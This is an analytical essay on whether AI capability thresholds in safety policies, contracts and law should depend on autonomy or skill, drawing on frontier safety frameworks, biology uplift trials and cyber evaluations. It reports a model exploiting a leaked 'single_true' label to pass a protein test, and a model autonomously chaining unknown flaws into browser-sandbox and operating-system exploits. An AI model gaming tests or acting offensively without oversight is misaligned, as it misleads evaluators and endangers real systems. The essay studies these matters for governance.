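# Should AI milestone clauses depend on autonomy or on skill?

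## What is a milestone clause, and what can it depend on?

A milestone clause is a term in a policy, contract or law that changes someone's duties or rights once an AI system reaches a stated level. AI companies write these clauses into their safety policies, where the level is usually called a capability threshold. Businesses have also put them into contracts with one another, and legislators have put them into statutes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which had set capability thresholds. Drafters agree much less about whether a threshold should measure a system's skill at a task or its ability to do the task with nobody directing it.

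OpenAI's clause on biological and chemical weapons illustrates the parts of a milestone clause. In the wording that METR reprints, a model reaches the "High" level when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The assistance must exceed what that person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

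The property measured here is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with the system's help. The level depends on who gets the help (a novice), what they can make with it (a known weapon) and the 2021 baseline. OpenAI itself is the judge. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision. If a model reaches High, the *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

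The next level up, "Critical", is stricter and requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A model reaches this level if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to laboratory equipment, carry a biological threat through the full engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention". So even for a single risk, the policy already measures two different things, a model's ability to help a person and its ability to work without one.

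### Four things a clause can measure

The property a clause measures is its hinge. Four hinges account for most of the wordings in use.

Skill is how well a system performs a task it is given, regardless of who plans, checks and connects the steps. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure of skill alone. It scores systems from 0% to 100% on tests adapted from those psychologists give people. A score of 100% stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

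Economic value is what the system's work is worth. METR's example is a definition of AGI that depends on generating $100 billion in profit, and a commercial contract has included a test of that kind.

Autonomy is the ability to carry a task from goal to result without human direction or repair. One condition for "Critical" cyber capability in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at that level in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

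Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, and a statute might cover every model above a stated number of operations. Lawmakers use compute, which is harmless in itself, as a stand-in because they expect large training runs to produce capable models. Skill can be a stand-in too. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the leaders, has a "General Capability Threshold". Below it, a company runs only low-cost evaluations for catastrophic risk, on the reasoning that a generally weak model is probably not dangerous.

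A milestone clause can also depend on several things at once. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition combines autonomy, skill and economic value. A system that outperforms people at most paid work but needs someone to steer it would not qualify, and presumably neither would an autonomous system whose skills nobody pays for. Anyone ruling on whether such a clause has taken effect must first decide how much autonomy, skill and economic value it requires.

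### Rating skill and autonomy separately

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and proposed rating systems separately on performance, generality and autonomy. Performance compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. Autonomy has six levels, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that works fully on its own.

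The scales correlate because better performance makes more independence practical. But in the paper's terms, capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy without determining which level people choose. People with a system that could work alone may still prefer to use it as a consultant, for safety, for teaching or because they enjoy doing the work themselves.

Levels of AGI appeals to a drafter because it is clear. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI by how well a third party could rule on them, gives it high marks for stating exactly what role autonomy plays. The scheme is less help in making the ruling, because Morris and colleagues deliberately supply no benchmark and decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. A contract that simply named "Expert AGI" would therefore leave the parties arguing over the test. An overall rating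 can also hide a dangerous strength in one area. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that gains strength in chemical engineering before it does in ethical reasoning.

Later writers have tried to fill the gaps in this scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on it with a taxonomy of the mental abilities a test should cover. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the distinction between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse.

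In practice, a system can have great skill but little autonomy, or act autonomously with little skill. A model might answer a chemist's questions as well as the best specialist in the field and spot a mistake in photographs of the apparatus, but lose track of the work if left to run the project for a week. The simplest computer worms, by contrast, copy themselves from machine to machine through one known flaw without anyone steering them, and can do nothing else.

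*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four real systems on autonomy, generality, the complexity of their goals and efficacy, meaning the power to affect an environment that matters. A Waymo self-driving car is rated two levels above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and one level below it on generality. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, gets the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which can operate a computer. The ratings are judgements, and several are debatable. Still, a clause that depended on that autonomy scale alone would treat a Go program and a computer-using assistant alike. AlphaGo is rated two levels lower on each of the other three scales, because it plays one game, pursues one goal and can change only the state of the board.

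### Autonomy as an ability and autonomy in use

"Autonomy" has a second ambiguity, which causes more trouble in drafting. It can mean what a system could handle alone, or how much independence people actually give it (exercised autonomy).

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on exercised autonomy, or something close to it. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name the levels after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and work, and at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver who only clears blockages and signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read a log and use an emergency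 off-switch.

The running example moves one agent through all five levels while keeping its model, its tools and the request the same. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A weak agent can be high on the scale if its job is simple, and a strong one can be at the bottom if it has to ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

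The test that Feng and colleagues propose measures something slightly different from their definition. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting, then by giving advice, then by doing more, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help that suffices sets the level, so the test measures ability. If an agent could do everything alone but its designers made it ask permission, the test would rate it as fully autonomous, although the definition would class it as closely supervised.

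The gap can be wide in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models from that period, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

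Anthropic notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures how long the agent ran and the other how long a human would need for the same task. But the growth was smooth across model releases, and it should have jumped if ability alone were driving it. Habit also mattered. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The evidence covers one company's product, used mostly by programmers, but it shows that a clause tied to exercised autonomy could take effect because customers supervised the agent less, even if the model had not changed.

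### Five tests for a trigger

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) sets out criteria for choosing thresholds, which he calls tripwires. He starts from commitments that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay if it has to. He proposes that a good X connects to a plausible threat, could do very great damage, calls for mitigations that are hard to put in place, guides the design of a decisive test, and might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also left aside enforcement, transparency and accountability. Including them suggests five tests for a trigger: it should track the harm, fire early enough to act on, be measurable, resist gaming and have a credible judge.

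A trigger tracks the harm if it fires when the danger is present and not otherwise. Autonomy thresholds have drawn complaints for failing to do this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the High threshold for cyberattack requires "automating" the work, when AI might give human attackers an enormous boost well before it automates anything. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that fails until a user clicks "approve". A company's framework may class the first as more dangerous, though the two differ by only a single click. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* instead sets thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a listed threat scenario. That tracks the harm almost by definition, but the difficulty then lies in deciding what counts as substantial.

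Timing matters because the important precautions are slow to build. Karnofsky lists models that reliably refuse dangerous requests, security strong enough to stop thieves taking a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and a plan for countering models that seek power for themselves. A clause triggered after a public release or a theft is also too late because, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes, anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's training to refuse. Economic milestones look weak here because a system has to be in use before it earns anything. Morris and colleagues add that law, ethics or custom may keep a capable system from ever realising its value.

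Karnofsky suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could, in principle, run and use within a year or so. For weapons advice, that might mean having a model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way left to show that the model has it, so Karnofsky would have the company act as if it does. Easier tests can come first, because a model that fails one will presumably fail the limit eval, but this helps only while models still fail the easier tests.

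The company that runs the test also bears the consequences of the result, which gives it a reason to game it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, discusses an example from Anthropic's safety policy before its February 2026 rewrite. Crossing a higher threshold could trigger very costly precautions or even a pause, and Anthropic argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. The incentive exists whatever the clause depends on, but some criteria are easier to evade. If the clause depends on exercised autonomy, a developer could add an approval button that users press without reading. If it depends on compute, a developer could shift work out of the training run. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for compute-based controls, would therefore also count the computation used to prepare data and run the model.

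The last test is who judges whether the milestone has been reached. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, but outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund conclude that the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". Feng and colleagues would instead have third parties such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR test an agent privately and certify the highest autonomy level at which it may operate. The developer would need a new certificate if the tools or the setting changed. Using a published scale does not make a judge independent either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision of Levels of AGI remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. Later sections apply the five tests to clauses that companies, contracting parties and legislators have used.

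### One model, three clauses

A hypothetical case shows how much it can matter what a milestone clause depends on. A model beats specialists on written tests in biology and computer security. Working alone, it finishes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. It has earned its developer very little because few customers have it yet. Three clauses, also hypothetical, apply to this model.

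| Clause | Hinge | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must add safeguards once a model outscores specialists on written tests | Skill | Yes |
| The developer must add safeguards once a model completes a day's skilled work without human intervention | Autonomy | Yes if a 50% success rate is enough; no if the clause requires 80% |
| A business partner loses its rights once the system has earned $100 billion in profit | Economic value | No |

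The "yes" in the first row may be premature. Karnofsky warns that answering questions about weapons falls well short of reliably guiding an amateur through making one, so high scores on a written test are little more than a warning sign.

The second row looks like a drafting detail, but the success rate decides the outcome, and the right rate depends on the job. Suppose each attempt at a task is an independent coin toss. If the model can tell success from failure, as with a break-in that either opens the machine or does not, five attempts give it a 1 − 0.5⁵ chance of at least one success, or about 97%. Now suppose the project consists of four such tasks in a row, with nobody checking in between. The chance of getting through all four is 0.5⁴, about 6%. (Real attempts often fail twice for the same reason, so the 97% is optimistic.)

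If a person sits beside the model and only tells it to try again when a stage has failed, each stage takes two attempts on average, and the four-stage project takes about eight. The person contributes no skill beyond recognising a failure, yet the words "without human intervention" exclude this arrangement. That exclusion is hard to defend if the risk is people misusing the model. But if the worry is a system that its operators cannot stop, the person's presence matters a good deal, because someone who can tell the model to try again can probably also tell it to stop.

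The profit clause is not triggered, and even a far more capable model would not trigger it if the developer kept that model in-house and sold nothing.

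## When is skill alone enough to cause harm?

A model can be dangerous without autonomy if a person supplies everything it lacks. Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest case. Someone trying to make one already has the intent, can do the physical work and can often tell when a step has failed. That person may lack expertise, which a model can provide by answering questions.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used its model Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The scientists supplied the purpose and the laboratory training themselves. A clause that took effect only once a model could work unsupervised would not have applied to their work.

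### What the company thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) sets separate thresholds for existing and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for existing kinds if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

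For new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, Anthropic considers a different user, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model reaches the threshold if it can replace the world-class specialist the team would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of such specialists, and it compares the team's prospects with those it would have had using the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic uses the phrase "end-to-end" to describe what the team could accomplish with the model, not what the model could do autonomously.

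OpenAI's High level is close to Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons, since it concerns a novice, a known threat and the tools available in 2021. The equivalent in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches this level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Expected harm depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed, so Google has to estimate both as well as the quality of the model's advice.

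The fixed baselines matter because if a company compared each new model with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold. Google's framework partly reintroduces this problem at a later stage. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

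Only OpenAI adds a condition about autonomy. At its Critical level, the condition is that a model can complete the full cycle "without human intervention" for any "regulated or novel" biological threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats this wording and gives the example of a model that does everything from design to deployment by itself.

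This condition usually wouldn't catch anything that High would miss, because a model that could do the whole job could presumably also help a novice do it. The condition mainly changes what OpenAI must do. Reaching High delays a release, whereas reaching Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. The condition would also cover a model acting without a malicious user, in which case nobody would be receiving uplift.

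Laboratory robots make the condition more plausible. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software work, includes a real laboratory trial in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. Assembling DNA is a single routine step, far short of a full cycle.

The consequences differ between companies as much as the thresholds do. Anthropic plans to keep its current protections for models that could help with existing weapons, including filters on dangerous answers and controls on who may bypass them. For new weapons, it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of request and share policy recommendations on the most worrying threats. It also recommends much stronger security for the whole industry at that point, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone. Anthropic's higher threshold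 therefore moderately extends existing work, while OpenAI's would stop a project, so OpenAI would probably want much more proof before declaring that a model had reached it.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

These thresholds describe what a model could help people do, which no company can observe directly before release. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI uses written tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score it treats as a sign, though not proof, that the model has reached the capability level.

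OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests for the High level. On three of them, the indicative threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge (know-how that people normally pick up only by doing the work), the threshold is the score experts get as a group when their most common answer to each question is counted as the group's answer. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, which lowers its scores, so OpenAI also reports an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct.

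| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Adjusted score | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | Only after adjustment |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | Yes |

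OpenAI counts this as three tests out of four above the threshold. The result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how the questions Astra declined are scored. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully, so it was right on 38 of the other 44, or 86%. If it would have done as well on the questions it declined, it passes the 80% threshold. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have gained about four more marks and finished at 70%. OpenAI's adjustment gives an upper bound, which is the right way to err if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous model, but a company that wanted to report a low score could have left the adjustment out.

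The thresholds are less precise than their decimal places imply. Twelve scientists took the test on unpublished protocols, so the score of the second or third best mostly determined the 80th percentile. Nineteen took the test on published protocols, the only one Astra failed. It is odd that a model would fall short on well-known procedures but beat the experts on obscure ones. Differences in which experts took each test, or in how hard the questions were, may explain this.

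OpenAI also says that the tacit-knowledge test and the test on unpublished protocols may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them. It is considering retiring both. If it does, two tests will remain, one with a score above its threshold and one with a score below.

Based on this evidence, OpenAI treats Astra as High, as a precaution, but says laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". This follows a rule in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Some tests can help rule out a capability, but passing them does not establish that a model has it. OpenAI has treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule out the capability.

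OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity but not for biology. For biology, it relied on four tests of how well the model predicts the results of biological experiments. Three of the tests are based on unpublished data. Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest on a test with a threshold of 0.600, where it scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newer tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set.

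All four tests are proxies for skill at designing something new. But the autonomy condition also covers regulated threats, which already exist, so a model might meet it without that skill. No test on OpenAI's list has a model attempt a full cycle without people. The company argues that creative ideas and new designs are important bottlenecks on the way to Critical. That seems reasonable for an expert seeking a new weapon, but it is a weaker reason to think that a model could not make a known weapon alone.

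SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra separately. Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of questions about human pathogens and six points lower on another biology test. But when asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers without help, a version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69%. Although this compares only one pair of models, it suggests that written questions could miss progress in multi-step work.

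### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Uplift thresholds concern people using a model, but written tests usually test the model without them. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether that would help a beginner in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. It was run at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants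 worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. Most were undergraduates, so they fit the description of people in Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons well, though that threshold also covers groups.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The AI group did get further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62.

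Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attaches a number to "significant" help or "meaningful" assistance, so it is unclear whether the help in this trial counts as either. Even if a clause set the threshold at doubling a novice's chance of finishing, this trial could not have shown whether the model crossed it, because only nine people finished in total. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power and a 5% two-sided significance level takes about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

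The reason for the small effect matters more for policy than its exact size. One explanation is tacit knowledge. Beginners can't learn manual skill from text, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If this were the only reason, better models would change little.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and identified the models' frequent wrong advice as another cause. Hong and colleagues had already noticed this problem on a task where the models had to work out which materials a participant needed. This barrier goes away as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those in the trial. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that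 the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and they warn against treating inexperience as a defence.

The wrong advice is also hard to reconcile with written tests, on which models of about the same date had beaten most specialists. But in an exam question, someone who knows what matters has already described the problem. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, ask a useful question and then recognise a bad answer. The trial also called for kinds of help, such as choosing materials, that a troubleshooting exam may barely cover.

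People with AI do far better than people without it on tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), involved ten people without scientific training, who answered written questions, and 47 people with scientific training, most of whom did one coding task each. Its tasks came from benchmarks, including the virology questions that OpenAI uses, and a model that does well on a benchmark will help a person do well on it too. The fourfold gain is therefore good evidence that novices can get the knowledge out of a model, but much weaker evidence that they can use it in a lab.

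However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites work showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The models of mid-2025 often failed to give accurate guidance. No one has yet shown how many beginners could follow it.

Laboratory trials come closer to the real question than written tests, but they are slow, which makes them hard to use as the trigger. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and OpenAI released Astra that September. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* accepts that long studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and proposes running trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks still mean what people think they mean. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate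 real effects, and that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

Trials of novices also provide little evidence about Anthropic's threshold for new weapons or OpenAI's Critical level, where the user is an expert or a well-funded team. An expert already has the hands-on skills and can spot a bad answer, so the same model might help an expert much more than a novice. It might also help less, if the expert already knows the information it can provide. GovAI calls for pilots of expert trials now, and expects many of the trials for critical threats to be substantially harder to design and run.

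Acting on written tests is therefore defensible for High, even though they are poor evidence of real uplift. A false alarm means some legitimate biologists are refused help, while a missed warning could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. This argument weakens as a threshold requires more of the developer. If crossing a threshold stops all further development, as Critical does at OpenAI, nobody is likely to accept a few dozen multiple-choice questions as enough reason to stop.

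### Tying a duty directly to a score

OpenAI uses test scores as one input to a judgement. A simpler kind of clause takes effect automatically when a model passes a set score. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, adopted one in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy. If a Magic model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of competitive programming problems, the company must introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

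Programming puzzles are harmless, so the score is a stand-in for general ability, much like the General Capability Threshold in METR's template for companies behind the leaders. The best LiveCodeBench score was 91.6% in June 2026, according to AGI Clock (2026), a website that collects benchmark results. A leading model today would be far past Magic's 50% trigger, even if this secondary source is slightly off.

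Once a test is saturated, every later model passes it. This doesn't weaken a clause that only has to take effect once. Saturation does harm when models reach the top score before they become dangerous, because the clause then takes effect too early and nothing is left to signal the actual danger. It also does harm when a company needs the same test to tell one level from the next. Magic's trigger avoids most of this trouble because it only leads to better testing. If the same score had triggered a halt in development, Magic would have been under great pressure to argue, correctly, that programming puzzles prove nothing about danger.

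A high score may also reflect memory instead of skill if the test questions and answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Keeping the questions secret helps, but outsiders cannot check a secret test, such as OpenAI's unpublished tacit-knowledge test. LiveCodeBench instead keeps adding new contest problems, but 50% on this year's problems may not mean the same as 50% on last year's, so a clause has to name the edition.

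A test can also give away its answers by accident. On a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to find the true binders among five candidates without being told how many of them were binders. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a label in the test's software that contained the phrase "single_true".

Benchmark scores are also only weakly linked to performance at real work. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder successor to a popular biology benchmark. It replaces multiple choice with open answers and requires models to find the relevant files or papers themselves. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model, though the broad types of task were the same. A clause set at 60% on the older version, for example, might take effect years before one set at the same score on the newer version, even though both are meant to measure skill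 in biology.

xAI's policies show how hard it is to keep a number in place. In a draft from February of that year, xAI (2025) gave 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test as an example of a possible threshold, with the average expert virologist's 22.1% for comparison. OpenAI uses the same questions, and Astra's raw score on them was 55.8%. By August the virology figure had gone. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had two other numbers, which the company kept in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December. A model could be deployed if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

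Neither number measures skill. The limit on restricted questions measures how well a model refuses, and a model of any ability can meet it with enough refusal training. It would be a sensible check on a safeguard, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be if someone stole the weights and trained the refusals away, which is the situation that most worries biosecurity specialists. A model could also lie in 49% of the trials and still meet the honesty limit.

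Even so, xAI ran into trouble with the honesty limit when its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 did badly on MASK, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. xAI said the result raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the post points out that the framework made no exception for coding models. The author also found that xAI had not said whether the model met its limit on restricted questions, and considered both limits nearly meaningless.

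xAI reinterpreted a number when it became inconvenient, which seems to count against using numbers. A defender might reply that the number also let readers with no access to the company see the reinterpretation. Numbers can also take less time and fewer people to produce. A small developer can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, whereas Active Site needed eight weeks and 153 people. METR relies on the same saving of time and labour in its template.

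xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contains neither limit. The company now decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". That may well produce better decisions, because a judgement can take account of saturated tests and wet-lab trials in a way that a fixed percentage cannot. It also means that if another model does badly on MASK, an outsider will have no published limit to hold against the result.

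## What happened when a threshold required work without human intervention?

OpenAI has never rated a model Critical in biology, so it has not yet had to decide what "without human intervention" means in that field. It had to decide for cybersecurity in August 2026, when tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits (code that turns a flaw into access or control) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A hardened system has extra defences, so one flaw is rarely enough to take it over.

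The High level also mentions automation. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers working at scale, "including by automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats automation as a requirement for High, but the word "including" suggests that it is only an example. If so, a model that made human attackers far more productive could count too. Critical does require the model to work without human intervention, so a model that could break into the best-defended systems in the world, but only with a specialist telling it where to look, would stay at High.

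As in biology, the High threshold mostly affects release, while the Critical threshold requires a halt to development. Since February 2026, OpenAI had been deploying models it treated as High in cybersecurity.

### How OpenAI tested for it

Security researchers who use AI to look for flaws normally point it at parts of a program they know well, suggest ideas and redirect it when it gets stuck. For its most demanding tests of Astra, OpenAI let its experts supervise the model only "for safety and validation". The experts could not share their knowledge or ideas with it, or influence what it investigated. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, built copies of the software and some common research tools. It also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that take on parts of a job.

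One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown flaws into a working exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the core of a hardened operating system, where Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

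Strictly speaking, people did intervene in the browser test, by noticing that the model's first success did not count and telling it to continue. But they did not suggest how to do it, and a real attacker would also have noticed the problem when the exploit failed on an ordinary computer. The operating-system test needed no such correction, so the claim that Astra can do this kind of work alone does not depend on whether the extra instruction counts as intervention.

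OpenAI's automated benchmarks are weaker evidence about autonomy. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component, along with the code that fixed each one, and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit. Astra scored 100%, even on its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one.

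OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unknown flaws that it found along the way, so memory probably doesn't explain most of its ability. Still, a test in which the model is given a flaw at the start mainly measures skill at a set task. Most of the evidence on the "without human intervention" requirement comes from the two supervised tests.

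### Did Astra defeat "many hardened" systems?

OpenAI also hired Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, to run Astra on a benchmark of 226 challenges involving real software and devices. Each challenge sets an objective, such as gaining a certain kind of access, and contains no planted flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the objective matters because a newly discovered flaw may be in code that nobody runs, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

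Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. The labels are predictions of difficulty, which may be why Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. It solved none of the seven challenges labelled Elite. If those had been no harder than the Hard ones, Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder.

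| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code (at best of four attempts) | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of software like that used inside OpenAI | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Reaching an objective on real software and devices | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios with several stages (average success) | Irregular | 27% | 59% |

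Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra successfully attacked a browser in Irregular's test, the sandbox was switched off, so an attacker would have needed another flaw in normal use. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, in which Astra got through a browser's sandbox, but the test conditions differed. Irregular tested without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and ran it at a very high reasoning setting. Different targets may explain the rest of the gap between the results.

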